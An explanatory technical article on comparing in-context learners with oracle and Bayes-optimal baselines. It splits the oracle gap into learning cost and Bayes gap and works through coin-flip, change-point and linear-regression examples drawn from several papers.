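# Oracle baselines for in-context learners: comparing a model with a predictor that knows the true task

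## What an oracle baseline is and what the gap to it contains

In-context learning happens when a trained model adapts to a task from the examples in its input, while its weights stay fixed. For example, a language model given three English words with their French translations can infer that it should translate a fourth. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) studied this ability in a simple setting. It trained a transformer (the neural-network architecture behind most language models) on prompts that listed input-output pairs from a class of functions, such as linear functions, then tested it on functions it had not seen in training. The transformer learned new linear functions about as well as least squares, the standard method for fitting them.

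An error rate alone isn't enough to judge an in-context learner, because some error is unavoidable in tasks with randomness, such as predicting the flips of a fair coin. Researchers therefore compare the model with a reference predictor, often an oracle, which is given some fact about the current task that the model must infer. An oracle is usually easy to build in a synthetic experiment, since the experimenter generated the task and knows its true parameters. The oracle gap is the model's expected loss minus the oracle's.

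Part of the oracle gap comes from not knowing the task at the start, and every learner has that part, however good it is. Only the rest of the gap matters for judging the model, so a large gap doesn't always mean that the model is failing.

### Three predictors

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) defines a task as a probability distribution over sequences. For example, a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time is a task. The task distribution, or prior, gives the probability of each task. A simple prior makes every probability of heads between 0 and 1 equally likely. To produce a test sequence, an experimenter draws one coin from this distribution and flips it repeatedly.

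The oracle for this set-up knows the coin's bias. For the 70 percent coin, it gives heads a probability of 0.7 on every flip, regardless of the earlier flips, so it does no learning. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, use documents whose words all come from one hidden topic, which their oracle observes. They note that this oracle is "not a function of the context". Strictly speaking, it is therefore not a candidate solution to the problem the model faces.

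The Bayes-optimal predictor knows the task distribution but not the current task, and it has the lowest average loss of any predictor in that position. It keeps every possible coin in play. Each flip multiplies the weight of every bias by the probability which that bias gave to the outcome; the predictor rescales the weights so that they sum to one, and its next prediction is the weighted average over all the biases. For a coin of uniformly random bias the whole procedure collapses into a one-line rule, known as the Laplace predictor:

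probability of heads = (heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2)

Before any flip the rule gives one half. After a single head it gives two thirds, and after two heads three quarters.

The trained model is given neither the bias nor an explicit statement of the prior, and has only what its weights learned from the training sequences. If there were enough of those sequences, and they came from the same task distribution as the test, the Bayes-optimal predictor is a fair, information-matched baseline, meaning that it has the same information as the model.

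### Splitting the gap under log loss

Add and subtract the Bayes-optimal predictor's expected loss, and the oracle gap comes apart:

oracle gap = (Bayes-optimal loss − oracle loss) + (model loss − Bayes-optimal loss)

oracle gap = learning cost + Bayes gap

Splitting the gap this way is useful because neither the Bayes gap nor the learning cost can be negative on average, and because only the Bayes gap depends on the model. The task distribution and sequence length determine the learning cost.

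Both pieces have an exact meaning under log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a predictor gave to what happened. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit: a probability of one half costs one bit, and a probability of one quarter costs two. Suppose outcomes follow a distribution P while the predictor uses Q. Its average excess over a predictor that uses P is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

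KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)],

which is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise.

The model receives only the sequence, not the task, so its average loss depends only on ξ, the overall distribution of sequences across all tasks. The Bayes-optimal predictor assigns probability ξ(x) to a sequence x, so the Bayes gap is KL(ξ‖model), as Genewein and colleagues derive. By the same reasoning, the learning cost is the divergence of ξ from the true task's distribution, averaged over tasks. This equals the mutual information between task and sequence, which is the average number of bits of information a sequence provides about the task that produced it.

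A coin whose bias is drawn uniformly at random illustrates the split. The oracle knows the bias but still can't predict the flips with certainty, and its loss averages 0.721 bits per flip over all biases. The Bayes-optimal predictor has an expected loss of 1 bit on the first flip. By the third flip it has seen zero, one or two heads, which are equally likely under the uniform prior. It then gives heads a probability of one quarter, one half or three quarters, with expected losses of 0.811, 1 and 0.811 bits, which average 0.874. A model that has learned nothing and always gives heads a probability of one half has a loss of 1 bit on every flip.

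| Flip | Oracle that knows the bias | Bayes-optimal predictor | Learning cost | Bayes gap of "always one half" | Oracle gap of "always one half" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.721 | 1.000 | 0.279 | 0 | 0.279 |
| 2 | 0.721 | 0.918 | 0.197 | 0.082 | 0.279 |
| 3 | 0.721 | 0.874 | 0.153 | 0.126 | 0.279 |

This model's gap to the oracle is the same on all three flips, even though its first prediction is the best possible without knowing the true task. By the third flip, a better learner could remove 0.126 bits of the gap, while the other 0.153 bits are unavoidable without that knowledge. A large learning cost can similarly obscure a fall in the Bayes gap.

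### The same split for squared error

Many experiments ask for a number instead of a probability and score it by squared error. Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, use a classical identity for this case:

risk = Bayes gap + posterior variance

Here a task is a function f, the context holds noisy examples of it, and the risk is the expected squared distance between the model's answer and the true value f(x) at a new input x. The best answer for a learner that sees the context but knows only the task distribution is the posterior mean, which is the average of f(x) over all functions, weighted by their probability given the context. For a fixed context and x, the model's error is the sum of two differences, the posterior mean minus f(x) and the model's answer minus the posterior mean. Squaring this sum gives the two squares plus a cross term.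 The cross term averages to zero because the first difference averages to zero over the posterior and the second doesn't depend on f. The first square averages to the posterior variance and the second to the Bayes gap, so the risk is the sum of these two averages.

An oracle that knows f has zero error when predictions are scored against the noise-free value, so the oracle gap is the whole risk, and the posterior variance is the part of that gap that comes from having to learn f from the context. If the experimenter scores against noisy outputs instead, the noise variance adds equally to every predictor's loss and cancels when one loss is subtracted from another.

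In a toy case, the task is a single unknown number with a Gaussian prior of mean 0 and variance 1, and each example is that number plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. The posterior variance is 1 before any examples, one half after one, and one third after two. A model that always answers 0 has a risk of 1 however many examples it sees, and after two examples, two thirds of that risk is avoidable.

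Wakayama and Suzuki note that the identity extends to a broader family of losses, and *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) restates the Bayes gap for predictors that output a whole probability distribution. Jeon (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of In-Context Learning*, divides the error slightly differently, into irreducible error, meta-learning error and intra-task error. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (2024) writes the latter two as Kullback-Leibler divergences. Intra-task error is the same as the learning cost, since it comes from not knowing the current task when the learner already knows what all the tasks have in common. Meta-learning error comes from having to learn what the tasks have in common from a limited number of training sequences, and it is part of the Bayes gap.

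Some of this gap may be unavoidable with the available training data. Cagnetta and Christensen consider an ideal learner that must estimate D topics over a vocabulary of K words from N training documents of T words each. On new documents about the same topics, its excess loss over a predictor that already knows the topics is about D(K−1)/(2NT) nats per word (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). Better use of the same documents cannot remove this excess, but more documents can reduce it. A Bayes gap may therefore reflect too little training data as well as a poor model.

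### Two words that mislead

Labels in the literature do not match these distinctions. *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers* (2026) reports a "Bayes-Optimal Classifier" computed from the true latent parameters of each task, which makes it an oracle in the terms used here. It reached 84.6 percent accuracy on one classification task, where the transformer reached 78.3, and 84.0 percent on another, where the transformer reached 83.0. Some of the 6.3-point gap on the first task may be unavoidable error from having to infer the task from examples, and the comparison cannot separate this from the transformer's own shortcomings. A reader who takes the label at face value will attribute the whole gap to the transformer.

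The term "oracle" is not very informative unless a paper states what the oracle knows. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) uses it for a predictor that knows the parameters of the prior from which the tasks come but must still infer the current task from examples, which makes it Bayes-optimal. The paper describes its Bayesian reference models as "privileged with knowledge of the true data-generating process". In Wakayama and Suzuki's experiments, the oracle knows only which family of functions the task belongs to, and some other oracles know only when a task changes.

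An oracle is also an improper predictor in the everyday sense, because it uses knowledge that no learner in the model's position has. In learning theory, "improper" instead means that the learner may choose a hypothesis from outside the class under study, a notion that *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (2026) credits to Pitt and Valiant in 1988. *Logistic Regression* (2018) describes a well-known improper algorithm that mixes the predictions of all the members of a finite class, which keeps its total excess loss over the best member below a constant.

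In the coin example, the Bayes-optimal predictor is improper in the learning theorist's sense, although it uses no forbidden knowledge. It is a mixture of coins, and its probability of heads rises from one half to two thirds after one flip lands heads, while any single coin's probability stays fixed. The oracle is proper in the same sense because it is one of the coins, even though it uses forbidden knowledge of which coin is being flipped.

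### Why training pushes a model toward the Bayes-optimal predictor

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains why ordinary training on log loss leads a neural network to apply Bayes' rule without being programmed to. In the paper's training loop, each iteration resets the network's memory, draws a new task from the task distribution, generates a sequence from that task, and adjusts the weights to lower the log loss on the sequence.

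The loss is computed from only the sequence and the network's predictions, without the task. Averaged over many rounds, it is therefore the expected log loss on sequences from the overall mixture ξ, which equals KL(ξ‖model) plus a constant that doesn't depend on the weights. This is minimized when the model's distribution over sequences equals ξ. The model's next-symbol predictions then also match those of ξ, which are the Bayes-optimal predictor's posterior-weighted averages. Training in effect computes the inference in advance and stores it in the weights, so the trained network can adapt without further weight changes.

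The argument assumes that the network can represent the Bayes-optimal predictor (a condition called realizability), that training finds the minimum, and that there are enough sampled sequences for their average to approximate the true average. Ortega and colleagues warn that on inputs that never occurred in training, especially sequences longer than those in training, accuracy depends on how the network happens to generalize.

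They also ran the coin example. They trained a small recurrent network (one that carries a memory state from each symbol to the next), with 20 memory cells, on 1,000 batches of 100 sequences, each ten flips long. Projected onto two dimensions, its memory states formed a lattice that closely resembled the grid of head and tail counts, the only information from the sequence that the Laplace predictor uses. This is good evidence about what the network stores, but it does not measure the Bayes gap. Genewein and colleagues cite later work in which trained networks reached Bayes-optimal prediction on several kinds of synthetic sequence. However, Joo and Klabjan (2025), in *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning*, found transformers that performed about as well as the Bayes-optimal predictor on short prompts but worse than it on long ones.

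Researchers have not settled how far the guarantee holds when its conditions are only roughly met. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) describes extending it beyond exact realizability and perfect optimization as an open direction. Large language models pose a further difficulty because no one can write down the distribution of tasks in their training text. Genewein and colleagues think such models will come closer to the Bayesian ideal as they improve, but list limited data, limited expressivity, imperfect optimization and unfamiliar inputs as reasons a given model may fall short of it.

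### How the learning cost grows

In the coin example the learning cost falls with every flip. Its running total keeps growing all the same, only more and more slowly. Cagnetta and Christensen give an exact formula for the Bayes-optimal predictor's average loss on an alphabet of K symbols under a uniform prior, and with K = 2 it reproduces the coin figures above. Far into a sequence the learning cost on the next symbol approaches (K−1)/(2t), where t is the number of symbols so far and the unit is again 1.44 bits. K−1 is the number of free parameters, one for a coin. Summing 1/t over a sequence of length N gives roughly the logarithm of N, so the total learning cost grows by about

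½ log₂ N bits per parameter.

Doubling the sequence length adds half a bit per parameter to the total. For the coin, the total from the exact formula is 2.74 bits after 100 flips, when the oracle's own loss is 72 bits, and about 4.4 bits after 1,000 flips. An oracle gap that is still large per symbol on long sequences must therefore be mostly Bayes gap, at least when the task has few parameters.

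How long the context must be for the approximation to hold depends on the number of parameters. With 64 symbols and 128 observations, the leading term gives a learning cost of 0.36 bits on the next symbol, but the exact value is 0.22. Subtracting the approximation from a measured oracle gap would make the model look 0.14 bits better than it is.

Feder, Urbanke and Fogel (2025) explain the logarithm intuitively in *The Universality Lens*, using an idea from data compression theory. After N observations, a learner can estimate a parameter to within about 1/√N. A fixed range then contains about √N distinguishable values, and specifying one takes ½ log₂ N bits. Rissanen established in 1984 that this is the smallest attainable excess, and Clarke and Barron derived more precise asymptotics in the 1990s.

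The growth law applies to tasks with continuous parameters, but if the prior covers a finite list of tasks, the total levels off. Ortega and colleagues explain that the Bayes-optimal predictor assigns to any sequence at least the true task's prior probability times the probability of the sequence under that task. Its total excess over the oracle therefore cannot exceed log₂(1/prior probability). With 1,024 equally likely coins, the limit is 10 bits for sequences of any length.

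These comparisons come from information theory and predate neural sequence models. Researchers working on universal coding compared a compressor that does not know the source of its data with one that does, and called the extra length of the compressed file regret or redundancy. Feder and colleagues trace this work through Gallager in 1979 and Davisson and Leon-Garcia in 1980. Statisticians also used oracle estimators long before anyone studied in-context learning. For example, an estimator that is given the set of nonzero coefficients provides a standard for one that must infer the set from the data.

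### What holds only on average

A model can beat either reference on a single sequence. Suppose a fair coin lands heads three times in a row. The oracle gives each head a probability of one half and loses 3 bits. The Laplace predictor gives the heads probabilities of one half, two thirds and three quarters, which multiply to one quarter, so it loses only 2 bits. It beats the oracle here because the flips happened to look like those of a biased coin. Averaged over all eight possible outcomes of three fair flips, the Laplace predictor loses 3.19 bits and the oracle loses 3. A test set is a finite sample of such sequences, so a slightly negative measured gap can be due to chance rather than a bug.

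The oracle's advantage holds for each task separately, because the divergence from any task's true distribution is never negative. Among predictors that don't know the task, the Bayes-optimal one is guaranteed to do best only on average over the task distribution, so another can beat it on a particular task. For example, a model that always predicts one half loses 3 bits in three flips of a fair coin. It ties with the oracle and beats the Bayes-optimal predictor, here the Laplace predictor, by 0.19 bits on average, even though it ignores the earlier flips. On coins far from fair, it does worse than the Laplace predictor by a larger margin. With a two-headed coin it still loses 3 bits, while the Laplace predictor loses 2.

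Feder and colleagues reproduce a theorem that limits how common such wins can be. For any rival predictor, the tasks on which its expected total loss is more than γ bits lower than that of the Bayes-optimal mixture have a combined prior probability of at most 2^(−γ). A rival can therefore beat the mixture by more than ten bits on at most about one task in a thousand, weighted by prior probability.

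A Bayes-optimal predictor's oracle gap varies widely between tasks. Over 100 flips, the Laplace predictor's gap averages 2.74 bits across coins, but it is 6.66 bits for a two-headed coin, because the prior puts little weight on similarly extreme coins and the predictor takes longer to converge. An experimenter who tests a model on a few hand-picked tasks and subtracts the average gap of the Bayes-optimal predictor from the model's oracle gap can therefore get a positive or negative Bayes gap even when the model is exactly Bayes-optimal.

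## Sequences that change partway: oracles told when the change happens

The coins in the previous section keep one bias for a whole sequence. If the bias can jump partway through, a predictor has to infer both the current bias and when it last changed. An experimenter can tell an oracle either of these facts or both, and the oracle gap measures something different in each case.

In *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) trained transformers and recurrent networks on coin flips whose bias jumps at hidden times and stays constant in between. They compared the networks with several reference predictors given different amounts of information about the current sequence.

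### From full knowledge to none

The ground truth is the process that generated the sequence. It has the biases and the switching times, so it always predicts with the correct probability. Regret here means excess loss over the ground truth, so the ground truth has zero regret.

The KT Oracle has the switching times but not the biases. It estimates each bias with the KT estimator, which Krichevsky and Trofimov published in 1981:

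probability of heads = (heads so far + ½) / (flips so far + 1)

The Laplace predictor adds 1 to each count, but the KT estimator adds only ½, so after a single head the KT estimator gives heads a probability of 3/4 instead of 2/3. The KT estimator is Bayes-optimal under a Beta(½, ½) prior, which favours coins with extreme biases. The KT Oracle resets both counts to zero at every switch because flips of the old coin carry no information about the new one.

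Suppose someone flips a two-headed coin twice, then swaps it for a two-tailed coin and flips that twice. The sequence is heads, heads, tails, tails, and the ground truth has zero loss on it. The KT Oracle gives the two heads probabilities of one half and three quarters. It resets at the swap and gives the two tails the same probabilities. The product of the four probabilities is 9/64, a loss of 2.83 bits. Without the reset, the KT estimator's counts still include the two heads when the first tail arrives. It gives that tail a probability of one sixth and the next one three eighths, for a total loss of 5.42 bits.

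Partition Tree Weighting, or PTW, has neither the biases nor the switching times. It has a prior over the times and averages over the possibilities, much as the Laplace predictor averages over biases. Veness, White and colleagues (2012), in *Partition Tree Weighting*, define this prior by repeated halving. With probability one half, the whole sequence is a single segment. Otherwise it splits at the midpoint, and the same rule applies separately to each half, down to single flips. The probability that PTW gives to a sequence follows the same pattern:

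PTW(sequence) = ½ KT(sequence) + ½ PTW(first half) × PTW(second half)

KT assigns the four flips above a probability of 3/128. PTW assigns each half a probability of 5/16, the average of 3/8 for one segment and 1/4 for two. For the whole sequence, PTW averages 3/128 and (5/16)², which gives 31/512, a loss of 4.05 bits.

| Reference | Knows the biases | Knows the switching times | Loss on heads, heads, tails, tails |
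|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | Yes | Yes | 0 bits |
| KT Oracle | No | Yes | 2.83 bits |
| PTW with the KT estimator | No | No, but has a prior over them | 4.05 bits |
| KT estimator without resets | No | No, and assumes there are none | 5.42 bits |

On this sequence, the KT Oracle's loss is 2.83 bits higher than the ground truth's because it doesn't know the biases. PTW's loss is another 1.22 bits higher because it also doesn't know when the coin changes. A network that matched PTW exactly would therefore have a gap of 4.05 bits to the ground truth, but only 1.22 bits to the KT Oracle.

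Veness and colleagues prove bounds on these losses. For any sequence of n flips and any fixed bias, the KT estimator loses at most ½ log₂ n + 1 bits more than a predictor that knows the bias. If the coin changes once, halfway through 256 flips, the KT Oracle's regret is therefore at most 9 bits. PTW loses at most 3 bits more than the KT Oracle, because its prior gives that pair of segments a probability of one eighth.

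PTW's prior assigns much less probability to a change one flip earlier. A cut after flip 127 appears only at the eighth halving, and the simplest allowed partition that contains it has nine segments and a prior probability of 2⁻¹⁵. This restriction on partitions keeps the running time only slightly more than proportional to the length of the sequence. It also means PTW is optimal only when the switching times follow its prior.

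LIN, the other reference predictor that isn't told the switching times, builds on a method by Willems that averages over every possible partition. It is likewise optimal for its own prior over switching times, not for PTW's. The choice of prior affects regret. Veness and colleagues compared several such methods on coin flips with randomly placed changes, averaging over 50 runs. PTW had clearly the lowest regret when there were few segments, but a method that can approximate Willems's weighting did slightly better when changes were frequent.

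### Which knowledge is out of reach depends on training

Genewein, Delétang and colleagues found that transformers and recurrent networks could closely approximate the Bayes-optimal predictor for the switching pattern they were trained on. The networks received only the coin flips but behaved as if they inferred both the switching times and the biases. If PTW's prior generated the training sequences, PTW is the baseline with the same information as the networks, and its extra loss relative to the KT Oracle comes from having to learn the switching times.

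The KT Oracle is a fair reference, though, when the switching times are the same in every training sequence. For example, if the bias always changes after every 20 flips, a network can store that schedule in its weights, even though the biases themselves are new each time. If the biases also follow the KT prior, the Bayes-optimal predictor for this training distribution is the KT Oracle, which resets its counts every 20 flips, and a network can fairly be expected to match it. PTW and LIN aren't given the schedule, so a network that beats them has learned it rather than improved on Bayesian inference.

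The same network would do badly if the experimenter tested it on sequences that change every 30 flips. A Bayes-optimal predictor whose prior allows only one schedule gives every other schedule a probability of zero, and no amount of evidence can raise it. The network may be less rigid, but its training never rewarded it for adapting to changes at other times. A large gap between the network and the KT Oracle on this test would mostly reflect the mismatch between training and test.

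In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) measured such a mismatch. Their main reference, which they call informed Bayes, is the Bayes-optimal predictor for the training distribution. The sources in this experiment produce pairs of symbols. Each symbol takes one of eight values and follows its own Markov chain, so its next value depends only on its current one, with probabilities given by a fixed matrix.

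In training, these matrices never changed within a sequence. In the test, Feder and Urbanke replaced one or both of them after 256 pairs, without telling the transformer or informed Bayes. Informed Bayes keeps updating as if the source were the same, so it mixes evidence from the old and new sources. Regret jumped at the change and then declined slowly, and the transformer's regret stayed close to that of informed Bayes throughout the sequence. After 1,024 pairs, replacing both matrices still left the transformer 0.350 bits per prediction worse than with an unchanged source.

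An oracle told when the source changes could discard the old evidence at once, so it would have a large advantage here. A predictor with the right prior for the training data has almost the same difficulty as the transformer, so the oracle's advantage doesn't show that the transformer infers poorly. The transformer has difficulty because it hasn't learned that sources can change.

Feder and Urbanke also predicted that two new matrices would add twice as many bits as one, because the two chains are independent and their divergences sum. One new matrix added 0.173 bits, so the prediction for two was 0.345 (the figures are rounded), close to the measured 0.350. This agreement is weaker evidence of Bayesian inference than the match between the regret curves because, as they point out, any predictor that treats the two chains separately and symmetrically will show the doubling, even if it is not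 close to optimal.

### One change point, four levels of information

Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, varied the information given to the model as well as to the reference predictor. Their task is linear regression with one change point, and each prompt has 30 input-output pairs. One set of weights generates the outputs up to the change point, and an independent set generates the rest, with Gaussian noise throughout.

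In training, they drew the change point uniformly from steps 10 to 20. In the test, they fixed it at step 12 so that a model couldn't do well just by treating the middle of the range as the change point. They averaged the squared error over 5,000 test sequences. They supplied information about the change through the positional encoding, the part of a transformer's input that marks each item's place in the sequence. This let them vary the information a model received without changing its architecture or training objective.

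| Information level | What the model receives about the change |
|---|---|
| No information | Nothing |
| Support known | The range of steps in which the change will occur |
| Known in advance | The exact step, from the start of the sequence |
| Known afterward | The exact step, once the change has occurred |

Dudley and colleagues describe their baselines as "matched to the information available to the model". For a model given the change point, the baseline is an oracle that fits ridge regression to only the examples from the current segment. Ridge regression is a form of least squares that pulls the weights toward zero, and with the right penalty it gives the posterior mean under the Gaussian prior on the weights. The oracle is told when the rule changes but still has to learn each rule from examples, as the KT Oracle has to learn each bias.

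For a model without the change point, the baseline is a Bayesian average over the possible change points:

prediction = Σ (probability of a change at step k, given the examples) × (prediction if the change was at step k)

If the old rule keeps fitting the data, later change points gain weight. When new examples stop fitting it, the average shifts toward a change that has already happened. This shift can build up over several examples, and the baseline doesn't need a separate step to detect the change.

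The known-in-advance transformer's error closely matched the oracle's, and the support-known transformer closely tracked the Bayesian average. If Dudley and colleagues had compared every model with the oracle, the support-known model would have looked much worse, even though most of its extra error came from not being given the change point.

The models differed most at the first example after the change. The known-in-advance model had no examples of the new rule, so its error rose to about the level of a predictor that uses only the prior. The other three still applied the old rule, and their errors were almost ten times the baseline level. One step later, the known-afterward model was told when the change had happened and immediately matched the known-in-advance model. The remaining two needed several more examples to recover.

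The uninformed models also did worse before the change. Dudley and colleagues attribute this to hedging. The new rule could first apply at step 11, with a probability of 1 in 11. An ideal predictor that doesn't know the change point has no examples of a new rule yet, so its best guess under that rule is zero, and it shrinks its old-rule prediction by one eleventh. This adds error if the old rule still holds. The model that knows the change point in advance can rely fully on the old rule until step 12.

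Hedging is part of the learning cost because it lowers the average error over all the change points to which the predictor assigns some probability. But no training sequence changed before step 10, so an ideal predictor that has learned this range would gain nothing by hedging during the first ten steps. Any extra error in those steps would be part of the Bayes gap.

The "no information" label is misleading for a related reason. The model gets no explicit signal, but every training sequence changed between steps 10 and 20, so it can learn that range from the data. Dudley and colleagues call it functionally equivalent to the support-known model, and the two recovered in similar ways. Its matched baseline is therefore the Bayesian average over those eleven steps, because an average over all possible steps would use less information than the model has.

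Testing only changes at step 12 also limits the comparison somewhat. The Bayesian average is optimal only over the whole range of changes from step 10 to step 20, so a predictor that favours early changes could beat it at step 12. A close match at that step is good evidence that the model behaves like the Bayesian average, but measuring the Bayes gap would require testing the full range.

In another version of the task, the new weights were roughly the old ones with their signs reversed. The old examples carried information about the new rule, so an oracle that discarded them was no longer the best predictor that knows the change point. Dudley and colleagues replaced it with a baseline that estimates the old weights, reverses their signs and uses the result as a prior for the new ones. The known-in-advance transformer closely matched this baseline too. It could have shown a negative gap against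 the original oracle just by learning how the two rules were related.

The pattern also held for sequences of 40 states from a linear dynamical system, in which each state depends on the one before. Dudley and colleagues placed the change at a step drawn from 15 to 25 in training and at step 17 in testing. The model that wasn't given the change point tracked a Bayesian average, while the model that was given it matched an oracle that knew the change point but had to estimate the dynamics.

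They also construct a transformer that approximates the Bayesian average as closely as desired. It keeps running totals of the examples and looks up the totals at each candidate change point with a separate attention head, a component that retrieves information from other positions. Eleven candidates therefore take about a dozen heads, while a known change point takes one. Their formula for the candidates' probabilities mistakenly omits the terms for examples before the change. They say these terms cancel, but the terms differ between candidates, because a change at step 10 has different examples before it than a change at step 15. The running totals contain enough information to restore the missing terms, so the construction can be repaired. It shows that suitable weights exist, and the experiments suggest that training can find weights that behave similarly.

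In some practical problems the time of a change is public, so an oracle that knows it is a realistic standard. Dudley and colleagues gave a pretrained forecasting model the dates of policy changes in Thai disease data from 1980 to 2021. Its error fell by about 25 percent on forecasts made shortly before a change, which were the ones most affected. Adding the dates of US Federal Reserve announcements also reduced error in forecasts of a short-term interest rate and a stock index. Neither experiment required retraining the pretrained model.

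### Giving the model the oracle's knowledge in a prompt

An experimenter can also try to put the oracle's knowledge into a prompt instead of marking the change point in the input. Genewein and colleagues tested this in their 2025 work on prompt tuning, using the simpler case of coins whose bias never changes. They pretrained a transformer and a recurrent network on sequences of 100 flips from coins of uniformly random bias, so that each network approximated the Laplace predictor. They then searched for a short prefix that would adapt the network to a new distribution of coins without changing its weights.

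The first target distribution contains only one coin, which lands heads 20 percent of the time. The oracle given its bias is therefore also the Bayes-optimal predictor, and no loss comes from having to learn the bias. Without a prefix, the Laplace predictor loses about 2.1 bits more than the oracle over 50 flips of this coin. A good enough prefix could remove all of that excess loss.

A prefix of six ordinary flips was too short. The best choice for the Laplace predictor is one head and five tails, after which it gives heads a probability of one quarter and its posterior over the bias is still wide. A much longer prefix with 20 percent heads would work, because the posterior narrows around 0.2 as the flips accumulate.

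Genewein and colleagues also tried soft prompts, which are vectors of real numbers that the search can adjust freely and need not correspond to any actual flip. With six such vectors fed in after the embedding layer, both networks matched the oracle's performance over the 50 flips used for tuning. Performance declined only slightly when they extended the test to 200 flips. The tuned prompt had given the network the fact that the oracle knows and the learner normally doesn't.

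The second target was a mixture of two coins, one with a 20 percent chance of heads and the other with an 80 percent chance. Each sequence comes from one of the two coins, chosen with equal probability. The ideal predictor gives the first head a probability of one half, then quickly settles on one coin. After eight heads and two tails, it gives the next head a probability of almost exactly 0.8, while the Laplace predictor gives 0.75. No prefix matched the ideal predictor, even when the soft prompt was lengthened from 6 vectors to 25.

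The reason is clearest for prefixes made of real flips. After h heads and t tails, the Laplace predictor's posterior over the bias p is proportional to

pʰ(1 − p)ᵗ

This curve has at most one peak, at the observed share of heads, but the target has two, at 0.2 and 0.8, with nothing between them. A prefix with mostly tails favours the first coin, one with mostly heads favours the second, and an even mix favours a fair coin, which the target doesn't contain. Longer prefixes only make the single peak narrower.

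The obstacle comes from the combination of pretraining and target, and isn't a general limit on prompts. If the pretraining distribution had contained only two coins, with 1/3 and 2/3 chances of heads, a prefix with equal numbers of heads and tails would leave both equally likely. With a uniform prior, however, a prompt can give evidence about which coin is present but can't replace the prior with a two-coin one.

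This argument doesn't strictly cover soft prompts, because they aren't sequences of coin flips and can change a network's internal state in ways that no such sequence can. Genewein and colleagues found that a soft prompt could make an *untrained* transformer predict random coins almost optimally over the length used for tuning. The failure of soft prompts on the two-coin mixture is therefore an experimental result that agrees with the Bayesian argument but doesn't follow from it.

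Fine-tuning all the weights of either network did match the ideal predictor's performance on the two-coin mixture. So did adjusting the transformer's weights through small added matrices, which takes fewer resources. Feder and Urbanke measured how much the right prior reduces loss by training one transformer on the same two coins and another on uniformly random ones. Over 256 predictions on the two coins, the first transformer's total loss was 2.293 bits lower than the second's, close to the 2.290-bit difference between the corresponding Bayes-optimal predictors.

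## Regression on a limited pool of training tasks: two Bayes-optimal references that disagree

In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg and colleagues (2022) compared transformers with least squares on linear functions. They drew a new function for every prompt, from the same distribution in training and testing, so a Bayes-optimal reference had only one prior to use. Real training data contain a limited number of tasks, and a model may later face others. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) reproduced this situation on a small scale in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. They drew a finite pool of linear functions before training, built every training prompt from a function in the pool, and tested the transformer on both the pool and new functions.

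This design has two Bayes-optimal references. One uses the pool as its prior and is optimal if every task comes from the pool. The other uses the wider distribution that the pool was drawn from and is optimal for new functions. A transformer's Bayes gap depends on which reference the experimenter subtracts.

### Deriving the two references

Each function is linear, with a vector w of eight weights drawn from a standard normal distribution. An example pairs a random input vector x with the output y = w·x + noise, where the noise has variance σ² = 0.25. A prompt contains up to 16 examples. Both references predict the dot product of the new input and the posterior mean of w, and they differ only in their prior over w.

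If the prior is a pool of equally likely vectors w₁, w₂ and so on, the posterior probability of each one depends only on how well it fits the examples:

probability of wᵢ ∝ exp[−Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / (2σ²)]

The posterior mean is the average of the pool vectors, weighted by these probabilities. Raventós and colleagues call it the discrete minimum mean squared error estimator (dMMSE), or the discrete estimator for short.

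If the prior is standard normal, it adds a penalty on large weights:

density of w ∝ exp[−Σⱼ (yⱼ − w·xⱼ)² / (2σ²) − |w|²/2]

This posterior is Gaussian, so its mean is at its peak. Setting the derivative of the exponent to zero gives

w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where the rows of X are the inputs, y lists the outputs and I is the identity matrix. This is ridge regression with a penalty equal to the noise variance.

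### A pool of two weights

A one-dimensional example shows how far apart the references can be. The pool contains the weights +1 and −1, the noise variance is 1, and ridge regression uses a standard normal prior. The true weight is 0.5, which isn't in the pool. The first example has input 1 and output 0.5.

A weight of +1 misses this output by 0.5, and a weight of −1 misses it by 1.5. Their likelihoods are proportional to exp(−0.125) = 0.88 and exp(−1.125) = 0.32, so the discrete estimator gives +1 a probability of 0.73 and −1 a probability of 0.27. Its estimate is 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46. The ridge estimate is 0.5/(1 + 1) = 0.25.

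Suppose further examples also have input 1, and the outputs keep averaging 0.5:

| Examples | Discrete estimate | Ridge estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.5 |

The discrete estimate happens to be closer after one example, but it then passes the true weight, 0.5, and converges to 1, the nearest weight in the pool. Its prior gives 0.5 a probability of zero, so more data only concentrate its posterior on the wrong weight. The ridge estimate starts too low and converges to 0.5.

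An experimenter would average over many tasks and noise values. With every input equal to 1, the average squared errors in the estimated weight are as follows:

| Test tasks | Examples | Discrete estimator | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool (+1 or −1) | 1 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Pool (+1 or −1) | Unlimited | 0 | 0 |
| New (standard normal) | 1 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| New (standard normal) | Unlimited | 0.40 | 0 |

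A transformer that had learned ridge regression exactly would have an error of 0.50 after one example on both kinds of task. On the pool, this is 0.05 worse than the Bayes-optimal reference, the discrete estimator. On new tasks, the transformer is optimal if the reference is ridge regression, but 0.06 better than "optimal" if the experimenter keeps using the discrete estimator.

A negative gap of this kind arises because the reference is optimal for a different set of tasks from the one used in the test, so a larger test set won't remove it. The same problem can occur when researchers compare language models with a reference that uses a prior the models were not given.

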